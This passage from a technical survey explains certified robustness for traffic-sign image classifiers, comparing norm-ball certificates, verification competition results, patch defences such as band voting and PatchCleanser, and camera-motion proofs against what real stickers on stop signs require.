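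*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a faster check that allows for altered images but gives an average guarantee instead of one for each image. In the paper's ImageNet test, the guarantee was that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs would pass the check with an answer that an attacker had changed. This limit does not apply to any particular class, so the rate for stop signs could be much higher.

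One comparison of the two main kinds of certificate used an L2 radius of 0.14. Smoothing with 2,000 samples had a certified accuracy of 56.08%, and a method that needs only one pass through a different network had 35.0%. For images of this size, a radius of 0.14 allows an average change of less than a tenth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The sticker's norm at the same resolution was 42.4, about 300 times larger.

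### What the proof covers

A norm certificate guarantees that one model's predicted class will stay the same for any perturbation of one image within a given norm ball. Engineers need a new proof whenever they update the model's weights, and for each new photograph of the same sign. With randomized smoothing, the certificate covers the whole voting procedure rather than the network inside it, and at a confidence of 0.999 the stated radius can be too large about one time in a thousand.

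A certificate in one norm also gives much weaker protection in another. On a 32 by 32 colour image, an L2 radius of 0.58 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.58 / √3,072, or about 2.7/255, because an attacker could change every value at once. An L-infinity certificate at 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of just 0.031, because an attacker could put the whole change into a single colour value. The sticker's L2 norm is nearly 200 times that radius.

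Researchers call a method sound if it never certifies a model that an attacker could fool within the ball, and complete if it always determines whether such an attack exists. Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete, as the example with two pixel values showed, so it can fail to find a proof even when no attack exists.

### Certified results on traffic signs

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent results for signs, which come from an annual competition between verification tools. The competition's sign benchmark, first used in 2023, contains three networks trained on German road signs in 43 classes. Most of the networks' weights can only be +1 or −1, to save memory and energy.

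| Input size | Parameters | Accuracy on German signs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 1.78 million | 96.45% |
| 48 by 48 | 0.91 million | 95.28% |
| 30 by 30 | 1.01 million | 81.54% |

For each network, the benchmark used three randomly chosen test images and L-infinity budgets of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in steps on the 0-to-255 scale, making 45 problems in total. A tool had up to eight minutes per problem to either prove that the network's answer never changed within the budget or find an image that changed it.

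No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 problems. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples in 36, usually in under six seconds each, and left nine undecided. The runner-up found 22, a third tool found one, and the other ten solved none. The undecided problems seem to be mostly those with the smallest budget. If the results for each image are listed in order of budget, as the running times suggest, α,β-CROWN found perturbations that changed the classifier's answer for eight of the nine images at 3/255 and for all nine at 5/255.

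These results are a poor guide to what certification could achieve on signs, because they cover only nine images, the networks' weights are unusually restricted, and the benchmark's description mentions no training for robustness. They do show that a sign classifier can be over 96% accurate on ordinary photographs without anyone being able to certify it, even at budgets far below 8/255.

Networks do much better when they are trained for provable robustness. Another benchmark in the competition uses image classifiers trained this way. The benchmark's designer tested each classifier on 10,000 images, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

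| Images | L-infinity budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% |

Raising the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 26 points. Road signs are plainer than CIFAR-10 photographs, so a sign classifier trained the same way might score higher.

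Verifiers can sometimes handle large networks. On an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the benchmark, though the three hardest took about 18 minutes each.

### Errors in the proving software

A certificate also depends on the correctness of the program that produces it. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once, and an unfinished entry did so 955 times. Some errors would be hard to detect. One tool reported proofs for all 200 problems on small vision transformers, in under two seconds each, while the overall winner proved 123. The 200 proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples and warned that the remaining problems might not reveal unsound tools.

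*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable flaws in an earlier certifier. Two were programming errors, and the third came from rounding in computer arithmetic. One error led the certifier to approve non-robust answers at a budget of 1.58, and the researchers built adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the approved test images. Someone could exploit this by publishing a model that falsely appears to be certifiably robust. The researchers responded by writing a certifier and proving its code correct, which removes this kind of risk but does not extend the guarantee to perturbations outside the budget.

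### Certificates for wrong answers

A norm certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same within the certified radius, but that answer may be wrong. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) builds on this to argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. The certified radius is a safe distance from the nearest image that gets a different answer, though researchers often describe it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already fooled the model, the nearest image with a different answer may be one that the model classifies correctly.

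Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns one class with probability 0.75. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, a sign classifier like this could certify every photograph as a stop sign at a radius of 0.17.

The same problem can arise with a useful classifier. Suppose a smoothed model is given an image of a stop sign with stickers on it, and 99% of the noisy copies are classified as Speed Limit 45. The model returns Speed Limit 45 with a certified radius of 0.58, as it might for a real speed-limit sign. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, even the best smoothed model misclassified more than a third of stickered stop signs, and the smoothing method could certify such an answer.

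*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* gives a partial reply, which is to run the certifier on each image the model receives in use. If an attacker can move an image by at most ε, and the received image has a certified radius of at least ε, then the original image lies inside the certified ball, so the attack did not change the model's answer. If the certified radius is smaller than ε, the model can refuse to answer.

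This reasoning is correct, and Cullen and colleagues accept it for an attacker known to stay within ε. But it guarantees only the answer the original image would have received, which may be wrong. It also fails for the sticker, because the clean sign is 6.1 away from the stickered one and the certified ball has a radius of only 0.58. Mangal and colleagues add that attackers can cause so many refusals that the model becomes useless.

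Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "guaranteed" could lead to "security theater", because a company that believes its model is provably robust may see no need for other protection. This is plausible, but they offer no study of how buyers or engineers interpret such claims, and recommend that researchers carry one out. A radius is hard to interpret without context. They point out that a radius of 2 might contain every other image in a collection or none of them.

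They argue that certificates help an attacker by revealing where adversarial examples cannot be, so they advise showing certificates only to trusted users. This advice seems less useful for cars, because anyone who has extracted the model from a car can run a certifier on it themselves.

### The case for certifying norm robustness

Mangal and colleagues accept much of the criticism of norm budgets, including that the budgets are both too narrow and too generous. They also acknowledge that companies use vulnerable models anyway and that few have adopted certified defences. They still consider norm certificates worthwhile for several reasons, not all of which depend on a realistic attacker.

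Their central claim is that norm robustness is a minimum requirement for using models where security is critical. Part of the argument is about what a model has learned. A classifier might mistake a cat for a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Tennis balls may often appear with dogs in the training data, but nobody would use one to tell a dog from a cat. A faint adversarial pattern means even less, so if it changes the answer, the model must be relying on something irrelevant, whether or not anyone ever attacks it.

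This is a good argument that sound recognition requires norm robustness, but sound recognition is different from road safety. If the only attackers use stickers and paint, a weakness that can be exploited only by altering the camera feed may never cause an accident. Random camera noise can be as large as an adversarial pattern, but it is very unlikely to take the same harmful form. A model can also withstand patches without withstanding faint changes across the whole image, as Levine and Feizi's classifier did. So norm robustness is necessary against an attacker in the camera feed, but nobody has shown that it is necessary against one at the roadside.

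Norm robustness also does not ensure that a model has learned the right things. A classifier that always answers "stop sign" is robust at any budget, and the digit classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues studied could be robust by relying on overall brightness. The argument about meaningless changes applies equally to moving a sign sideways by one pixel, which falls outside the usual norm balls.

When Mangal and colleagues call norm robustness the "bedrock" for other kinds, they mean partly that the methods carry over. For example, the rotated versions of an image do not form a norm ball, but researchers can describe each rotation by a few parameters, limit those parameters with a norm, and reuse the existing methods. This is a strong defence of the mathematics but a weaker one of pixel budgets, because the norm in this case limits an angle. An engineer could use the same techniques to certify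 a range of camera angles without choosing a pixel budget such as 4/255 or 8/255.

One objection to certifying against "any picture that a person would call a stop sign" is that nobody can formally define when two images have the same meaning. This seems right. A second neural network cannot supply the definition, because an attacker might fool both networks at once and make the certificate false. But a car maker can specify a sticker of a certain size or a camera tilt of a certain angle without defining meaning, and researchers have already certified models against both kinds of change.

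Mangal and colleagues also cite benefits outside security, such as models that cope better with unfamiliar data. They point to research on vehicles and similar systems in which more accurate vision models allowed stronger proofs of safety for the whole system. In one of those studies, models trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on the images where they were robust. A certificate might therefore indicate that an answer is more trustworthy, even with no attacker present. These are reasons to try robust training, and engineers can check each benefit directly, for example by measuring accuracy in fog. They should also measure any loss of accuracy from the training, since a model that loses 26 points is unlikely to make a car safer.

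### A lower limit on accuracy under attack

Mangal and colleagues also state precisely what a set of individual certificates implies about a model's overall performance. Let V be the share of ordinary inputs on which the model is correct and has a certificate at radius ε. Their theorem is that, for every attacker who changes each input by at most ε,

accuracy under attack ≥ V

If the model classifies an image correctly with a certificate, no perturbation within the ball changes the model's answer or the true label, so the answer remains correct. Accuracy therefore cannot fall below V, even if the attacker causes an error on every other image.

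For the table's CIFAR-10 classifier, V is about 35.49% at a budget of 8/255, measured on 10,000 test images. By a standard statistical bound, there is at most a one in a thousand chance that the true share is more than 1.9 points lower. An attack test can't provide this assurance, because a better attack may lower the result. Mangal and colleagues describe certification as a way out of the "cat-and-mouse game" in which a new attack defeats each new defence.

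The theorem assumes that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, and that the true label stays the same within ε of every ordinary image. Both assumptions are reasonable for photographs at small budgets. They fail for handwritten digits at a budget of 0.4, which is why the certified model that Tramèr and colleagues tested could have a V of at least 87% and still disagree with people about many altered digits.

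Mangal and colleagues also argue that certification does not always have to reduce accuracy. Suppose that a network's scores can differ by at most K times the distance between two images, and that the winning score leads by a margin of Δ. With a suitable definition of K, the network's answer is the same for every image within a distance of Δ/K, so computing a certificate takes one division. If different classes are far enough apart, a function exists that is accurate, robust and easy to certify this way, but Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that finding it may be difficult and may need a larger network.

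For a road-sign classifier, the theorem guarantees accuracy of at least V against someone who alters stored images or a camera feed by no more than ε, but it gives no lower limit on accuracy against the sticker.

### From a certified classifier to a safe drive

A sign classifier normally receives a cropped image from a detector, and its certificate covers that crop. If the detector misses the sign, there is no crop to certify. If the detector draws its box one pixel further left, the classifier receives a different image. In the earlier example, a one-pixel shift had an L2 norm of 15.2, four times the largest radius in the smoothing table, so a certificate for one crop would not cover the other.

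Researchers have begun to certify detectors too. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark based on a much reduced version of the YOLO v2 detector, on which the best tool proved 66 of 72 properties. Its images are only 52 by 52 pixels, while a 1,600 by 900 driving frame has more than 500 times as many pixels. Each property required only that at least one predicted box still report the right object, so a detector could satisfy it and also report a speed-limit sign that wasn't there.

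Each camera frame needs its own certificate. The earlier 45-metre approach lasts 3.4 seconds and contains 67 frames. At 110 seconds per frame, smoothing would take about two hours to certify them all, although small crops would be quicker. With a confidence of 0.999 for each frame, the chance that at least one of the 67 radii is too large could be as high as 6.7%.

Certified accuracy is also an average over separate photographs, whereas a car sees the same sign in many frames as it approaches. If a model is correct and certified on two thirds of test images, the remaining third might be scattered harmlessly across many approaches or might include every frame of one faded sign. To judge whether the car would stop, an engineer would have to combine the certificates with a model of tracking and braking, because some frames matter more than others.

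The theorem's lower limit applies to images like those in the test set. In the sign benchmark, the network with 96.45% accuracy on German signs scored 88.17% on Belgian signs and 81.50% on Chinese ones, although nobody had attacked the photographs and the test used only types of sign it had learned from the German data. An engineer could still run a certifier on each Chinese sign as the car approached it, but a successful proof would show only that small changes to the image don't change the network's answer. That answer could still be wrong, as nearly one in five was on the Chinese signs.

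## Guarantees stated for patches and camera movement

A proof that covers any sticker up to a given size, or any camera rotation up to a given angle, applies only to those changes, just as a norm certificate applies only within its ball. But an engineer can measure a sticker or an angle at the roadside and judge whether the limit is sensible.

### Voting over bands of the image

Levine and Feizi protect a classifier against patches by having it classify one vertical band of pixels at a time, with the rest of the image blanked out. Each classification counts as a vote for a label, and the band then moves one column to the right. A band that runs off the right edge continues at the left, so an image with 32 columns gives 32 votes. The final prediction is the label with the most votes.

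A patch can change a vote only if it touches the band. If the patch is m columns wide and the bands are s columns wide, the number of bands it touches is

m + s − 1

With bands 4 columns wide, a patch 5 columns wide touches 8 of the 32 bands. Suppose the vote on a clean photograph is 25 for "stop sign" and 7 for "Speed Limit 45". At worst, the attacker switches 8 votes from the stop sign to the speed limit, which leaves "stop sign" ahead by 17 to 15. Each switched vote cuts the lead by two, so the original lead has to be more than 16 to guarantee the answer, and here it is 18.

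A patch 7 columns wide touches 10 bands, so the attacker could turn a 25 to 7 vote into 15 to 17. The guarantee therefore fails, although there may be no real pattern that switches all ten votes. A vote of 27 to 5 would be safe against this patch. Even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee against a patch 14 columns wide, which touches 17 of the 32 bands.

The 7 by 7 sticker in the earlier example was too large for the L2 certificates, but the band vote depends only on the sticker's width, not its height or colours. Levine and Feizi state their result for square patches, but the same count covers a strip running from top to bottom of the image, or several stickers one above another in the same columns. The guarantee is also certain, because the classifier can count all 32 votes instead of estimating them from random samples.

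Unlike a norm certificate, a band vote on a stickered sign can also guarantee how the clean sign would be classified. For example, if the sticker is up to 7 columns wide in the camera image and the vote is 27 to 5, the same sign without the sticker must get the same answer. That answer can still be wrong, but the sticker did not cause the error.

The method's weakness is that a narrow band shows very little of the object. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier labeled 83.8% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 57.6% against 5-by-5-pixel patches. On ImageNet, with 42-by-42-pixel patches, the figures were 44.6% and 13.9%. Levine and Feizi let the network abstain when a band contained nothing useful. This made a large difference for handwritten digits, where many bands are entirely black, and almost none for CIFAR-10.

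### Covering the patch twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) blanks out a small part of the image instead of most of it, so it can use any existing classifier. The defender assumes a maximum patch size and prepares a set of masks, 36 by default, placed so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. For a 32 by 32 pixel patch in a 224 by 224 image, the paper's formula gives 64 by 64 masks.

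The classifier labels the image once under each of 36 masks. If all the labels agree, that label is the final answer. If they disagree, the defender tests each minority label again by keeping its mask in place and adding each of the 36 masks in turn. A minority label that stays the same under every second mask becomes the final answer. If none does, the majority label is the final answer.

The proof requires only that the classifier label the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. With 36 masks, that means checking 666 different masked images. If this condition holds and an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask covers the patch and the classifier answers correctly under it, so the first-round labels cannot all be wrong. A wrong minority label fails the second test, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. A correct minority label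 passes the second test under the mask that hides the patch, because no part of the patch remains visible. The final answer is therefore always correct.

The next table gives the certified accuracy of the best version on ImageNet. The last column converts each patch's size into centimetres, assuming that a stop sign 75 centimetres across exactly fills the image.

| Patch, in pixels | Share of the image | Certified accuracy | Width on a 75 cm sign |
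|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 2% | 62.1% | 11 cm |
| 64 by 64 | 8% | 46.1% | 21 cm |
| 112 by 112 | 25% | 20.5% | 37.5 cm |

For the smallest of these patches, the defended network's accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% without the defence. In Xiang and colleagues' test against a patch of that size, band voting had a clean accuracy of 44.4% and a certified accuracy of 14.0%.

These results are for photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, so they do not predict how well the method would work on signs. A stop sign may be fairly easy, because its shape, colour and lettering all identify it. Speed-limit signs are likely to be harder, because a mask of 64 by 64 pixels covers more than a quarter of the image's width and height and may hide the one digit that distinguishes 30 from 80. The classifier would then fail the two-mask condition. No defence could fully avoid this, because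 a patch as large as a digit can replace the digit, and people would misread the sign too.

The defender also has to guess the patch size in advance, and the guarantee is lost if the guess is too low. Overestimating the size does little harm at first. When Xiang and colleagues assumed a patch with four times the real area, accuracy on clean images barely changed and certified accuracy fell gradually.

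Speed is another limit. The more accurate setting took 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics card, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels nine metres in that time. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but had a certified accuracy of only 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest applying the defence to only some video frames, or running the masked images in parallel on several cards.

### Degrees and centimetres

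A small camera movement can change nearly every pixel in the image, but six numbers fully describe the movement, three for position and three for orientation. Researchers can therefore limit those six numbers instead of limiting the pixel changes directly.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) adapted randomized smoothing to camera movement in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*. They add random noise to the camera's position or direction, work out what the camera would see from each of 1,000 nearby poses, and combine the network's predictions. In the simplest case, the radius has the same formula as in ordinary smoothing, but the noise and radius are measured in centimetres or degrees. If the noise along one axis has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the winning label gets 84% of the votes, the combined prediction stays the same for any movement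 of up to about 10 centimetres along that axis.

Hu and colleagues tested this on 20 household objects in a simulated room, viewed from 2.8 metres away. They trained a separate network for each type of movement, on images that included that movement. The table shows the results for their larger type of network.

| Camera movement | Range | Accuracy without movement | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
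| Forwards or backwards | ±10 cm | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 86.7% | 70.8% |
| Up or down | ±5 cm | 94.2% | 89.2% |
| Roll (tilting sideways) | ±7° | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | ±2.5° | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | ±2.5° | 99.2% | 96.7% |

How much a camera movement changes the image depends on the distance to the object. Moving 10 centimetres towards something 2.8 metres away enlarges it as much as moving one metre towards a sign 28 metres away, which is more than the 67 centimetres that a car at 30 miles per hour travels between frames at 20 frames per second. If the same proportion held throughout an approach, about 34 certificates for adjacent ranges would cover every distance from 45 metres to 4 metres.

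Nobody has shown that this method would work on a road. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence and covers one kind of movement. The method also requires a dense three-dimensional map of the whole scene to work out what the camera would see. Hu and colleagues also tried smoothing on a real robot arm, without certificates, and it raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points in tests with ten small movements per image.

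Other researchers certify accuracy under rotation of the picture itself. On CIFAR-10, the method in *GSmooth* (2022) had a certified accuracy of 65.6% for any rotation of less than 10 degrees, and an earlier method reached 70.6%. A method that passed simple ranges of values through the network reached 20.2%.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors that combine a camera with lidar to find the car ahead. The guarantee covers the car turning or moving further away. The method divides the range of angles or distances into small steps and applies smoothing at each one. Neighbouring steps produce images so similar that an ordinary L2 guarantee covers everything between them. The proof therefore uses a norm ball without assuming that physical changes stay inside it.

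In a driving simulator, the best detector was guaranteed to find the car in 100% of the tests with rotation. In 53.23% of them, the predicted box was also guaranteed to overlap enough with the car's true position. These figures were 25.19 and 53.23 percentage points higher than for detectors with a single sensor. The proof relies on an assumption about how much the images can vary between steps, which Huang and colleagues checked by experiment.

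### Proofs for flat signs

Because a road sign is flat, an exact formula called a homography gives the new position of each of its points in the image when the camera moves. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to obtain proofs without random samples or a map of the scene.

As the camera turns, the value of each pixel follows a curve. It might go from black to white to grey as the edge of a letter passes. The method draws straight lines above and below this curve, based on sample angles. It then uses the curve's maximum rate of change to move the lines apart until the whole curve is certain to lie between them. A verification program checks whether any image whose pixel values all lie between their lines could change the network's answer.

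In the first results, Durand and colleagues could not certify a single image for turns of up to 5 degrees or movements of up to one metre on networks trained on German road signs, and 178 runs ended without an answer. The networks come from the verification competition, where the sign classifiers also did badly against pixel changes, so they are a poor basis for predicting what a better-trained classifier could achieve.

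Durand and colleagues also tested a network designed to inform a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify 16% of images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree. For handwritten digits, they could certify 76% of images for camera rotations of up to one degree, 25% at five degrees and none at ten.

These percentages are far below those of Hu and colleagues, but the two methods measure different things. Hu and colleagues trained networks on moved images and then replaced each network with a vote, which also makes the answers more stable. Durand and colleagues checked existing networks unchanged, and the runway network had received no training for robustness. The gap in percentages suggests that training matters a great deal, though the tasks were also very different.

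A limit stated in physical units can still be unrealistic. The 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a benchmark on camera movement, with limits such as 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. A camera on a moving car vibrates more than that. Such limits may be useful for comparing verification tools, but a proof at this scale gives a driver no more assurance than a proof for a very small pixel budget.

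### Several stickers, projected light and missing signs

Most patch certificates assume one patch, but the 2017 stop sign had several stickers. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) presents a defence against several patches and criticises band voting for relying on assumptions about patch size and placement that do not always hold. A defender could assume one patch large enough to contain all the stickers, but that patch would cover most of the sign if the stickers were at opposite ends.

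Xiang and colleagues extended their method to two patches by using every combination of two masks. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% for a single patch that covered 2%. With 36 masks, certifying an image against one patch requires checking 666 masked images, and certifying it against two would require checking 66,711.

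Certified accuracy also depends on the patch's shape. Xiang and colleagues reported 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area, including long thin ones.

Projected light is harder to fit into these guarantees because a projector can change the whole face of a sign. Engineers could perhaps set limits on the light's brightness, colour and position, as they do for camera angles, but none of the methods above does this. If someone removes the sign, the classifier receives no image of it, so a certificate for the classifier doesn't help. The car would need a map or some other cue to stop.

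The guarantees for signs also apply to single images, so their value as a car approaches a sign depends on how the car combines detections across frames. If the car remembers signs, a certificate for one frame before the braking point could be enough against a sticker meant to hide the sign, as long as the detector also finds the sign in that frame. The same car would need protection in every frame against a sticker meant to make a false sign appear.

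Some researchers have begun to test more than the first model in the chain. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tests an aircraft landing system in which a network finds points on the runway and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The researchers search for the camera rotations that cause the largest errors in this final estimate. This is an attack test, not a proof, but it measures errors in the estimate that the aircraft uses. The paper notes that most existing tests of this kind cover only image classification.

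### Testing patches on realistic signs

A patch certificate lets the attacker choose every pixel in the patch, without accounting for the limits that angle and lighting impose on a printed sticker. The *REAP* benchmark (Hingun, 2022) includes these limits. It uses more than 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs, and its software adjusts the patch to match each sign's position, angle and lighting before adding it to the picture.

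The results suggested that patch attacks may be less of a threat than researchers had believed. An attack's success in a simpler simulation also did not predict its success in the more realistic one. This fits the low success rates in the first trials on production cars.

A benchmark tests only patches that someone has designed, so a better attack might do more damage. A certificate covers every patch up to a certain size, but a model may fail certification because of a pattern that no printer could produce or no camera could record. With both results, an engineer could see how much of the gap between them might be due to unrealistic patterns.

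### One requirement, written in pixels and in centimetres

An engineer who wants a proof first has to decide which changes it should cover. The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust, according to its abstract (ISO, 2023). The abstract does not mention a pixel norm, and neither do the section headings in the chapter on assessing robustness, which list the "notion of domain", stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. The domain is presumably the set of inputs that a proof has to cover. An engineer who cites the standard should therefore also state which changes the proof allowed.

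A pixel-budget requirement for a stop sign might read as follows. All values in this version and the second are illustrative.

> For at least 90% of the stop-sign photographs in the test set, the classifier must output "stop sign" for every change of at most 8/255 to each colour value.

A company could meet this requirement with norm certificates for 90% of the photographs. Under a less strict reading, a failed PGD attack on each of those photographs would be enough. Either way, the company needs only the model and some stored images, and another laboratory can repeat the check exactly. But a classifier that misreads every sign with a sticker on it could meet the requirement, while one that withstands all stickers but not a faint pattern across the whole image would fail.

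A requirement in physical terms might read:

> The sign is 75 centimetres across and carries opaque stickers with a total area of up to 225 square centimetres, placed anywhere on its face. The car approaches at 30 miles per hour from 45 metres away, by day or at night with headlights. In at least 99% of approaches, the car must recognise the stop sign before coming within 15 metres of it.

The limit on area is about 5% of the sign's face. A company would have to test the whole system on a road, with stickers designed by someone who knows the model. If the car registered the sign on each of 299 approaches, the company could be 95% confident that the car would register it at least 99% of the time with those stickers and in those conditions. This assumes the approaches are independent and typical. If the car failed even once, the company would need more runs. The trials on production cars had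 only three runs for each combination of car, sign and patch.

Simulated approaches to the sign could replace some of the driving if engineers first compared a sample of them with results from the road. A benchmark like the one Hingun describes would help engineers choose the stickers, but it would not show whether the car registered the sign in time.

Patch certificates would cover stickers that nobody had thought of. A square sticker of 225 square centimetres is 15 centimetres wide. If the sign exactly fills a 224 by 224 image, the sticker is about 45 pixels wide and covers 4% of the image, which is between the first two patch sizes in the PatchCleanser table. The certificate would not cover the same area divided among several stickers, and it would not guarantee that the detector finds the sign or that the car registers it in time. The 299 approaches test all of that, but only for the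 stickers that the company tried, and an attacker can design others.
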